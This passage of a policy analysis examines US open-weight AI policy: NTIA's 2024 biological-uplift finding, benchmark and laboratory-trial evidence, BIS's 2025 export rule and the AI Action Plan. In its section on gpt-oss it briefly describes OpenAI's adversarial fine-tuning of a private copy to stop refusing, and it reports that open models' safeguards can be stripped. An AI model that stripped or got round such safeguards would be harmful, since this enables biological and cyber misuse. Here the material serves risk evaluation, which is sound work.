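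Some Americans reacted to the prospect of Chinese restrictions in the same way. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, saw the July reports as an opportunity for the United States to spread its technology while China guarded its models. As long as each country treats the other's restrictions as a chance to win customers, the kind of alignment NTIA had in mind would probably require an explicit agreement.

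In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. They could discuss withholding weights there, but that is far from agreeing to do so. Evidence of danger may influence Beijing more than American restraint would. If Chinese officials expect the Americans to run into trouble first, a well-documented American incident could persuade them to stop a similar release.

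Cyberattacks are the most promising subject for an agreement between the United States and China, because both governments have already proposed or imposed controls over them. An American restriction buys time only until a rival release makes it futile, and a Chinese ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code could delay that release.

How much time an American restriction would buy depends largely on whether Beijing applies the ban to general-purpose models or only to specialized hacking tools. General models can raise the same concern as specialized tools. Webster notes that American and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. If the ban covers only specialized tools, Chinese developers will keep publishing general models with growing hacking skills, and an American restriction will buy no more time than it would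 have without the ban. If it covers general models too, officials will have to decide how much hacking ability to allow. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, they may get some of these decisions wrong, and a wrongly approved model would spread around the world.

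## How the NTIA report weighed biological risk, and the evidence since

In July 2024 NTIA concluded that no existing AI model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. Researchers call such extra help "uplift". If no model provided uplift, publishing weights did not add to this danger, and restricting them could only have delayed a future threat.

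### The finding and its endnotes

The finding is one sentence in a passage about how easily people can pass on published weights. "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with public information online, NTIA wrote. The endnote cites no supporting study. It only names a possible exception, Google's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and links to a company blog post about it.

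The nearest thing to experimental evidence is a 2024 RAND Corporation study on AI and large-scale biological attacks, which NTIA cited in four other endnotes. NTIA used two of those citations to support doubts. It cited the study once when warning that earlier evaluations might not cover all the available models, and once when calling it "unclear" how the weapons information from open models compares with what people can get from search engines and closed models. Later on the same page, NTIA stated the result of that comparison as a fact.

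The RAND study also had a narrow scope. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) groups it with research on written plans and information searches, which does not show what people can do in a laboratory. In 2024, NTIA had little evidence for or against uplift.

### Where NTIA expected the finding to fail

NTIA limited its conclusion to the models available at the time. It thought future models might pose a risk if they became much better at multi-step reasoning, or if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected data about these weapons. Reasoning improved quickly, and by August 2025 both DeepSeek and OpenAI had published the weights of reasoning models.

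NTIA was also concerned about biological design tools, AI models that help scientists understand or design things such as proteins and DNA. Unlike language models, which mostly pass on existing information, these tools can produce new information. Some have only a few hundred million parameters, far below NTIA's cutoff of 10 billion, and the agency wanted to consider capable ones whatever their size.

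Developers cannot easily keep a published design tool harmless by leaving out some training data. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after Evo, a DNA and protein model, was released, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of viruses that infect humans.

Many such tools are already public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools. Of the tools the analysts classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The analysts found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain. A rule covering only large general-purpose models would miss these tools, and any new rule would come too late for those already published.

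NTIA's last qualification is that knowing how to design a weapon may not be the hardest part of building one. The builder also needs materials, equipment and the skill to use them, and the law already prohibits such weapons. A model could therefore give much better answers than a search engine without making it much easier for its user to build a weapon.

### The sample decision table

In an appendix, NTIA sketched how an agency might turn such considerations into a decision. The sample case is a malicious person inside the United States who uses AI to make a weapon. Experts would test the leading models to judge how much training a person would still need, and how hard the materials would be to get. The agency would then look up the possible responses:

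| Where the materials come from | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
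| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

"Models" here means restricting certain classes of model by limiting both the publication of weights and access to closed models. "Materials" means restricting specific materials. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune a closed model, for example with biological data.

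In one example NTIA considered, a person with a specialized master's degree can use a language model to make a weapon and can buy the materials from a specialty supplier without legal restrictions. The agency should then consider restricting either the class of model or the materials.

Restricting models is never an option when only people with doctorates can use them. When a model enables hobbyists or average people and the law already regulates the materials heavily, restricting the model is the only option, presumably because there is little room to tighten the rules on materials.

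NTIA meant the table as an illustration and noted that an agency might decide against any of the listed responses. Even so, officials would need an entry for whether a comparable foreign model is already available, and the table has none. The omission is odd because the report's own marginal-risk test includes models that are already published.

The omission would change some of the table's answers. Restricting models is a listed response in 11 of the 16 cells, but restricting an American model would buy no time in any of them if a Chinese developer had already published an equally capable one. In nine of those cells, the agency could restrict materials instead, which works regardless of which model a person has downloaded. The table lists no other response in the remaining two, where a model enables hobbyists or average people despite heavy regulation of the materials.

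### Models that outscore biologists

In July 2025, a year after NTIA's report, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as having "High" biological capability, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). A model reaches that level under the company's safety policy if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI was no longer willing to assume that its best model gave no such help, but this decision about how to handle the model is weaker evidence than a measured effect on real novices would be.

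Test scores kept rising. In April 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies the risks of new biotechnology, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the service's filter for biological content switched off. The model beat all the human expert scores on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests. Its results on longer tasks that require a series of steps were also strong but less conclusive.

Open models have passed the same mark. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, and compared it with 12 other open models, eight of them Chinese. One test covers practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, and a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a reference score of 31%, which is above the median for expert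 biologists. The 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%. Beam scored highest, but GLM-5.2 was only 0.3 points behind, and Kimi K3 scored 60%.

Users can strip out an open model's safeguards, and open models tend to refuse less even before that. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on a set of dangerous biology requests. The most cautious refused almost all of the requests, and no open-weight model came close to that rate. When Reflection ran the same benchmark, Beam refused 64.6% of the requests that a model should decline, and none of the eight Chinese models refused more than 35.9%.

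Better safeguards on closed models therefore raise the marginal risk of publishing an open one, unless another open model already offers the same knowledge.

### Novices in the laboratory

High scores on written tests do not show that a model can help a beginner do laboratory work, so Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The AI group chose among the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

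The participants worked for eight weeks in a real laboratory, without human guidance, on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus. Because the control group had internet access, the study is close to a direct test of NTIA's claim.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

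The less demanding measures mostly favored AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

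Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group came to think less of the models' help as the weeks went on. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong technical details.

For mid-2025 models, NTIA's finding was roughly right about finishing the work but probably too strong about making progress. The trial can't establish whether the same is true for later models, or for people with more training or time. Half of the participants studied a biological science, but hardly any had much practical experience. The trial also tested only closed models.

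### What the government has tested

NTIA wanted the government to do this kind of evaluation itself, but CAISI has published little of it for open models. In July 2026, CAISI measured how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models tested, but fewer than other Chinese models.

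This benchmark measures whether a model complies and how much relevant detail it gives. It does not check whether the answers are correct, so wrong instructions would score as badly as equally detailed working ones. CAISI's capability tests of GLM-5.2 covered hacking, software, mathematics and general science, but included no dedicated test of biological misuse.

CAISI's other evaluations of Chinese open models leave the same gap. For Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, it tested cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrated on hacking. An official could not learn from these evaluations whether a Chinese model already gave as much biological help as a planned American release. The existing comparisons come mainly from companies deciding whether to publish their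 own models.

### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI made the most thorough of these comparisons in 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The comparison was close to NTIA's marginal-risk test and used Chinese models as the main open baseline.

Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, reasoned that testing the model as released would reveal little, because an attacker could modify it. They simulated an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained a private copy to stop refusing requests, then trained it further to do as well as possible on biology problems with the help of a web browser. They trained another copy in a similar way for hacking, but it improved very little. OpenAI did not release either copy.

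The researchers compared the biology copy with three Chinese open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 below the High level.

- **Against o3,** the copy was one point better on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts rarely write down, and worse on OpenAI's other biology tests.
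- **Against the Chinese models,** it was generally the strongest. It roughly tied with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly beat DeepSeek on finding errors in laboratory protocols. All three were within the margin of error on long written answers about biological threats. On a new test of troubleshooting experiments, it was clearly ahead of its competitors.
- **On four further tests run with SecureBio,** it did about as well as o3 and averaged three to five points more than DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

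The gaps were small enough that accounts of them differ. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, while Wallace and colleagues report that their modified copy scored one point above the closed model on tacit knowledge. In both accounts, an open model scored close to a leading closed one on a test related to biological weapons.

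OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the release decision depended on two questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the High level. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the company's own training methods had not reached that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights, and Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision.

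By this evidence, withholding gpt-oss would have bought little time against biological misuse, except possibly in troubleshooting, because people could already download Chinese models of similar ability.

The comparison has biases in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the extra training or the same tools, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But they also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refused. Real attackers would have had to get around o3's safeguards, so this comparison understates what gpt-oss added. They call their estimate of the marginal risk noisy.

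### A Chinese model as the control group

Reflection compared Beam with a Chinese model, Kimi K3, in an experiment with 20 people who had no science background and at most an undergraduate education. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert scored the written plans, and nobody did any laboratory work.

Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, but one participant's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant.

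It nevertheless concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't show this because it had no group that used only the internet. The many zeros suggest that most novices would make no progress in five hours with either model. The score of 56 suggests that an occasional person might do much better, but groups of ten are too small to estimate how often.

The experiment was better suited to assessing marginal risk, or whether Beam adds to what Kimi K3 already offers. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", a rating it defines by comparison with similar open-weight models. So an American company considered its release acceptable partly because Kimi K3 and other Chinese models were available, and that reasoning would hold even if all of these models were dangerous.

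### Whether small steps add up

NTIA's test has no step for adding up small increases, and developers' own comparisons have the same weakness. Suppose a model begins to give novices real help when it scores 60 on a benchmark, and the best open model scores 45. Four successive releases that each add four points would raise the best score to 61, although each developer could truthfully call its own addition marginal.

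Wallace and colleagues saw this problem in their own method. They warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach high or critical risk without any single clear jump, and urged developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that increases in risk that each seem acceptable can add up to a substantial total.

The baseline has already moved in this way. In 2025 OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese models. In 2026 Reflection compared Beam with a newer group of mostly Chinese models that also included gpt-oss. American and Chinese releases can each make the other country's next release appear to add little risk.

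A comparison made on release day also goes out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that such a comparison does not show how much harm a model could do once people have fine-tuned it.

Whether these steps create real danger depends on how closely test scores track what people can do in a laboratory. The laboratory trial suggests that the scores are a weak guide. Models were already matching or beating experts on many biology tests in mid-2025, yet very few novices who used them could complete the laboratory work. If laboratory skill remains the main obstacle, scoring several points higher on a written test may add little danger. But later models might help more with the practical work, and Reflection's own laboratory trials were still at an early stage in November 2026.

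A fixed limit would deal with the gradual increase better than a comparison with the latest release. OpenAI's High level is one example, because whether a model reaches it does not depend on what others have published. In an experiment, an internet-only control group similarly gives researchers a reference point that does not rise with each new model. NTIA's sample table also started from what a person could do in absolute terms, although NTIA's rule for acting depended on marginal risk.

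However, an American limit applies only to American releases, so it buys time only if the American model would have been the first open model to reach a dangerous level of biological uplift. To know this, officials would also have to test Chinese open models for uplift.

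## The January 2025 export rule that exempted published weights

Less than six months after NTIA decided against restricting open models, another Commerce Department agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), placed export controls on closed ones. BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also included the first US export control on AI models, according to *The Parting Blow*, a client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

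BIS never enforced the rule, but the rule matters here because it made American controls depend automatically on what other developers, including Chinese ones, had published.

### Which weights needed a license

The control covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure Biden's executive order had used for reporting. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that BIS treated training computation as a reasonable stand-in for a model's performance. The rule was meant for the next generation of models. Its threshold was about double what the most advanced models of the time had used, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) reports that BIS did not believe any existing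 model met it.

A developer needed a license to send such weights to any other country. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied economies were excepted if they stored the weights in a highly secure facility outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS would start from a presumption of denial for companies based anywhere else, including those in Poland, which NTIA had named six months earlier as a friendly supporter of open models.

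The control applied to copies of the weights. In its guidelines for approved data centers, BIS did not prohibit companies from letting foreign customers query a model over the internet.

BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad on chips that US export rules cover. Gibson Dunn's lawyers thought few closed models anywhere would fall outside this claim, but they doubted that BIS could enforce it. Under the rule, a Chinese laboratory that had trained a large closed model on such chips would have needed US permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil.

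BIS justified the control partly by warning that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting help to make weapons cheaply. The control was poorly suited to that danger, because someone trying to make such a weapon would normally query a closed model or download an open one, and the rule did not prevent either. It was better suited to delaying foreign companies and governments that might buy, copy or steal the weights of a leading model.

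### The exemption and its justification

BIS exempted any model whose weights had been "published" as defined in the export regulations. Technology counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. WilmerHale's lawyers therefore thought the exemption would cover many open-weight models, though whether it covered a particular model could depend on the license terms.

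The exemption also covered private models built on published ones, up to a limit that law firms reported differently. Perkins Coie put it at 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations or 25% of the training total, whichever was higher, while WilmerHale put it at 10²⁵ or 10%.

BIS exempted published weights because it judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish them without a license "currently outweigh the risks". This went further than NTIA, which had found the evidence inconclusive. Both positions let developers keep publishing, and the word "currently" left BIS room to change its policy.

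Exempting published weights was an easy decision for BIS in January 2025. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, then among the strongest open models, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under half the rule's threshold. The exemption would matter only when someone published a model trained with much more compute.

At that point, the rule would have required an American developer that had trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations to get a license before giving a copy to one hospital group in Poland, and BIS would probably have refused. Yet the developer could have posted the same weights on a public website without a license, and the hospital group, the Chinese military and everyone else could have downloaded them.

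BIS evidently intended to exempt published weights. Its security guidelines for data centers holding controlled weights called for windowless server rooms and either constant guard patrols or intrusion detection, but ended with a clause stating that nothing in them should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

A developer could avoid the rule's controls by publishing a model's weights, though a company that earns money from a closed model has little reason to do so. But if the rule was meant to keep the most capable American weights from China, it left that decision to the developers.

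### How a Chinese release could free American models

Under the second provision, BIS did not control a closed model if its training had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one. A combination of widely used benchmarks would determine which published model was best. BIS reasoned that nobody planning to misuse AI would bother to obtain a weaker closed model when they could download a better one.

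The rule refers to the most advanced model "that has been 'published'" and does not mention nationality, so a Chinese open model would have counted.

In a hypothetical case, there are four American closed models, and the best published model is roughly at the level of Llama 3.1 405B. A Chinese developer then publishes a better model, and BIS estimates that training a model as capable as the new one takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

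| American closed model | Training operations | Before the Chinese release | After the Chinese release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | No license needed | No license needed |
| B | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | License needed | No license needed |
| C | 3 × 10²⁶ | License needed | No license needed |
| D | 6 × 10²⁶ | License needed | License needed |

The Chinese release cuts the number of controlled models from three to one, without any decision by the US government. An American open release of the same quality would have the same effect.

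If the Chinese developer is unusually efficient and needs only 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, the result depends on how BIS interprets the provision. Read literally, it would lift controls only on models trained with fewer operations than that, so B and C would stay controlled even though anyone could download a model as good or better. If BIS instead used the number of operations a typical American developer would have needed to reach the same level, controls on B and C would be lifted. Developers could ask BIS to confirm a model's status, so these disputes would probably have gone to the agency.

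Under the rule, a model can affect American controls only once its weights are released. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, but did not upload the full weights until July 27, according to Cheung and Wang. If BIS had been enforcing the rule, Kimi K3 could have affected the controls only from July 27.

Under this rule, a closed model would stay controlled until an open model caught up with it. The lag between open and closed models therefore shows roughly how long the control would last, though it is a poor guide to what a publishing ban would achieve. If open models trail by eight months, each new American model would be controlled for about eight months, assuming that training computation tracks capability reasonably well.

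The combined benchmark score is the weak point because open models have trailed closed ones by longer in hacking than overall. The rule could therefore have lifted export controls on a closed model that was still well ahead in hacking, the one task that worried officials.

### An unfinished repeal

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule. The under secretary in charge of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

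The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections mainly concern the chip quotas and country tiers, and don't address whether the government should control model weights or whether published ones should have been exempt.

WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) noted that BIS promised a replacement "in the future". On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review. It had described the plan as rescinding "portions" of the framework, which suggests that it meant to keep some of it. BIS then withdrew the draft, and the budget office announced the withdrawal on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*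 (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the May 2025 announcement. According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. GAO decided that the instruction not to enforce the export rule was also a rule under the Act, but BIS had not submitted it.

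A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile, a trade-information site, checked on August 26, 2026 still contained provisions on controlled model weights. An administration could use these provisions rather than draft an entirely new rule. But reviving the January 2025 rule as written would not restrict open models, because it exempted published weights.

The government can also restrict a closed model without the rule, as its brief controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The license requirement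 went further than the 2025 rule because it treated use of a hosted model as an export, even though the weights stayed on servers Anthropic controlled.

### Could the government license publication?

An article in the National Law Review points out that BIS's exemption followed from existing law, because the export regulations don't cover published technology. Commerce has some room to change this, since the exclusion is part of its own regulations and it has made exceptions before. A 2020 rule, for example, kept certain files for 3D-printing guns under control even when people post them online. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over technology exports, which Commerce mostly exercises. The department could try to write a similar exception for the weights of very capable models.

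Such an exception would require developers to get permission before they publish, and American courts are especially suspicious of such requirements. They faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government required licenses to post encryption software online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that some decisions had no deadline, and that applicants could not get meaningful review in court. The ruling is not binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then loosened its rules. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

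Model weights may not get the same protection as source code. Programmers write code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers produced by training, which nobody can read in the ordinary sense. A court could see them as closer to a machine than to a text. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and they publish them for each other to examine.

Courts could also take a middle position, as an appeals court did in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. If courts treated weights this way, the government would have to show that a restriction served an important interest without limiting much more speech than necessary.

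Chinese releases would make it harder for the government to show that a restriction prevents harm, because a developer could point to an equally capable Chinese model on a public website. The government would have a much stronger case if the American model were months ahead at designing pathogens. Measurements of the time a restriction buys could therefore become evidence in court, and a narrow rule for models with a demonstrated lead in a dangerous skill would be easier to defend than a general one.

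Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. Based on the objections in *Bernstein*, these might be clear criteria, firm deadlines and quick access to a judge. BIS's 2025 rule had a numerical threshold, which is a clear criterion but a poor measure of danger.

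### Controls that work before publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The 2025 framework tried to control advanced chips, the computing power of data centers, and model weights, all of which Gibson Dunn's lawyers identified as critical for training. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, only the controls on chips and data centers still have any effect.

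Limiting access to computing power is also the main way the United States can act against Chinese open models before they are released. Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centers even when they could not legally import those chips. The 2025 rule would have restricted this by barring many data centers with preferential access to American chips from training the largest models for Chinese customers. After abandoning the rule, Commerce planned to issue guidance warning the public about the consequences of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

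Controls on computing power raise no First Amendment question about weights, and they can make restricting American publication more useful. Suppose a Chinese developer would publish a model equal to a withheld American one after eight months. If a shortage of rented chips delays its training by three months, withholding the American model delays the release of an equally capable open model by 11 months.

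## The 2025 AI Action Plan and its case for American open models

On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through a problem step by step before answering. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did about as well in mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, a closed model previewed four months earlier. Anyone could download R1, modify it and sell products built on it. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

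Six months after NTIA assumed an American lead in open models, the best open reasoning model was R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. No American rule on publishing weights could have stopped its release.

### How Washington reacted to R1

The first proposals in Congress aimed to keep DeepSeek out. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban AI technology imports from China and exports to it. Read literally, the bill could have made downloading DeepSeek's R1 model a crime. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek's app from government devices. In April, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused the company of sending Americans' data to China and said it had probably used distillation to copy American models. Neither bill had passed by July.

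A device ban keeps officials from typing secrets into a service hosted in China. It doesn't affect copies of R1 that American companies run on their own servers, which don't send data to DeepSeek. American startups' use of the model still disturbed US officials, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). Some members of the administration also worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that American companies shared.

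These worries supported opposite policies. The government could encourage American open models to reduce Americans' reliance on Chinese ones, or discourage their publication to limit what China could learn from them. On July 23, 2025, the administration chose to encourage them in its AI Action Plan.

### Three benefits that any open model offers

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The passage on open models is in the first pillar and consists of two paragraphs of argument and five recommendations (archive copy in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The argument begins with three groups of users.

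Startups can adapt an open model "without being dependent on a closed model provider", which might raise prices or retire the model. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had helped write the Allen Institute for AI's comments to the White House, agreed in *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, published in Interconnects. He wrote that training a model from scratch is expensive and that modifying an existing one gives startups a lot of flexibility, but added that most startups doing this were using Alibaba's Qwen.

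Businesses and governments can also run open models on their own machines when they have sensitive data they can't send to an outside company. Lambert saw such uses growing slowly in fields like health care, and noted that larger companies were more hesitant than startups to use Chinese models.

The AI Action Plan argued that rigorous academic experiments often require access to a model's weights and training data. This argument supports more openness than the plan's policy does. A researcher who wants to know whether a model solved a test problem or had memorized the answer needs to search the training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private. Lambert therefore wanted more "fully open" models, with the data and code published too. He feared that without them, universities could have plenty of computing power but only outdated models to study.

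All three benefits are real, but a Chinese model can provide them too. A startup that builds on Qwen is just as independent of OpenAI as one that builds on Llama. The case for American models in particular therefore requires a different argument.

### Could an open model become a global standard?

The 2025 AI Action Plan bases its case for American open models on geopolitics. According to the plan, open models have "geostrategic value" because they "could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research worldwide", so America needs leading open models "founded on American values".

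The AI Action Plan does not explain how a model becomes a standard, but the likely process is familiar from other software. Suppose a company in Brazil adapts a model to answer questions about tax law. It collects examples, builds tests and writes software around the model. If it later switches to another model, it has to repeat the training, because the changes to the first model's weights don't fit the second. Researchers also tend to study the models their colleagues study, so that they can compare results. A popular model thus attracts more tools and users, and companies from its home country may find it easier to sell those users chips and cloud services.

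It is unclear how long such an advantage lasts. The Brazilian company can reuse its examples and tests, so switching to a much better model may well be worthwhile. NTIA found in 2024 that leading laboratories were building on the design of Meta's Llama 2. A year later, Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) described Qwen and DeepSeek as already the basis of academic research and industry adoption in China and many other countries. If the lead can shift that quickly, the United States could regain it and then lose it again.

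An open model also does not necessarily keep its developer's values after release. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions that Chinese censors suppress. A foreign government could just as easily retrain an American model to avoid subjects it dislikes.

The Plan also contains a second strategy for winning users abroad, which is in tension with the first. It tells the Commerce Department to help sell "full-stack" packages of American chips, models, software and standards. The Plan warns that failing to meet foreign demand would be "an unforced error" because other countries would turn to America's rivals. Chatham House thought these packages would make partners dependent on American technology, as many offices have depended on Microsoft's software. An open model reduces that dependence, since a country can run it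 on its own servers and keep it if relations with Washington worsen.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), used this independence as a selling point. At a 2025 meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers, he linked open models to sovereignty, privacy and customization, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The better this argument works on foreign governments, the less control Washington gets when they choose an American model, leaving it with the influence that comes from the model's popularity.

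If the standards argument is right, withholding an American model for eight months would also give Chinese developers eight months with less competition for users. A government deciding whether to restrict a model with a dangerous capability would have to weigh the time gained against the users lost. The AI Action Plan does not estimate how many users that would be.

### Five measures and what came of them

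The drafters wrote that the decision to release an open or closed model was "fundamentally up to the developer", while the government should create "a supportive environment". So the government would neither block publication nor require it. Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the Plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. By late 2026, the five measures for open models had got this far:

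| Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|
| Develop a financial market for computing power | No federal market by August 27, 2026 |
| Give researchers more private-sector computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | More than 600 research teams and 6,000 students supported |
| Build a lasting organization to run NAIRR | Operations center announced in September 2026 |
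| Publish a new national strategy for AI research | Unclear |
| Have NTIA bring people together to promote open models among small and medium-sized firms | Unclear |

The first measure addresses a real difficulty. Lambert explained that a startup that wants 1,000 AI chips at a low price often has to commit to them for two or three years. In a spot market, it could rent them for six weeks at the going rate. In a forward market, it could agree today on a price for chips it will need next spring. The Wilson Center found that the government had created neither market. In August 2026, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to set up platforms for financing computing infrastructure. These might help data center owners raise money, but any benefit to a startup that needs chips for six weeks would be indirect.

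NAIRR has done better. This National Science Foundation (NSF) program gives academics access to computing and other AI resources supplied by 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. It started before the Plan, so the administration can't take credit for all 600 teams. Jamison (2026) reported in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will jointly operate the new center. NSF has also begun a $100 million program that will initially support ten regional hubs, according to Bennet (2026) in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*. The Plan's section on open models did not ask for hubs, but they serve the same purpose.

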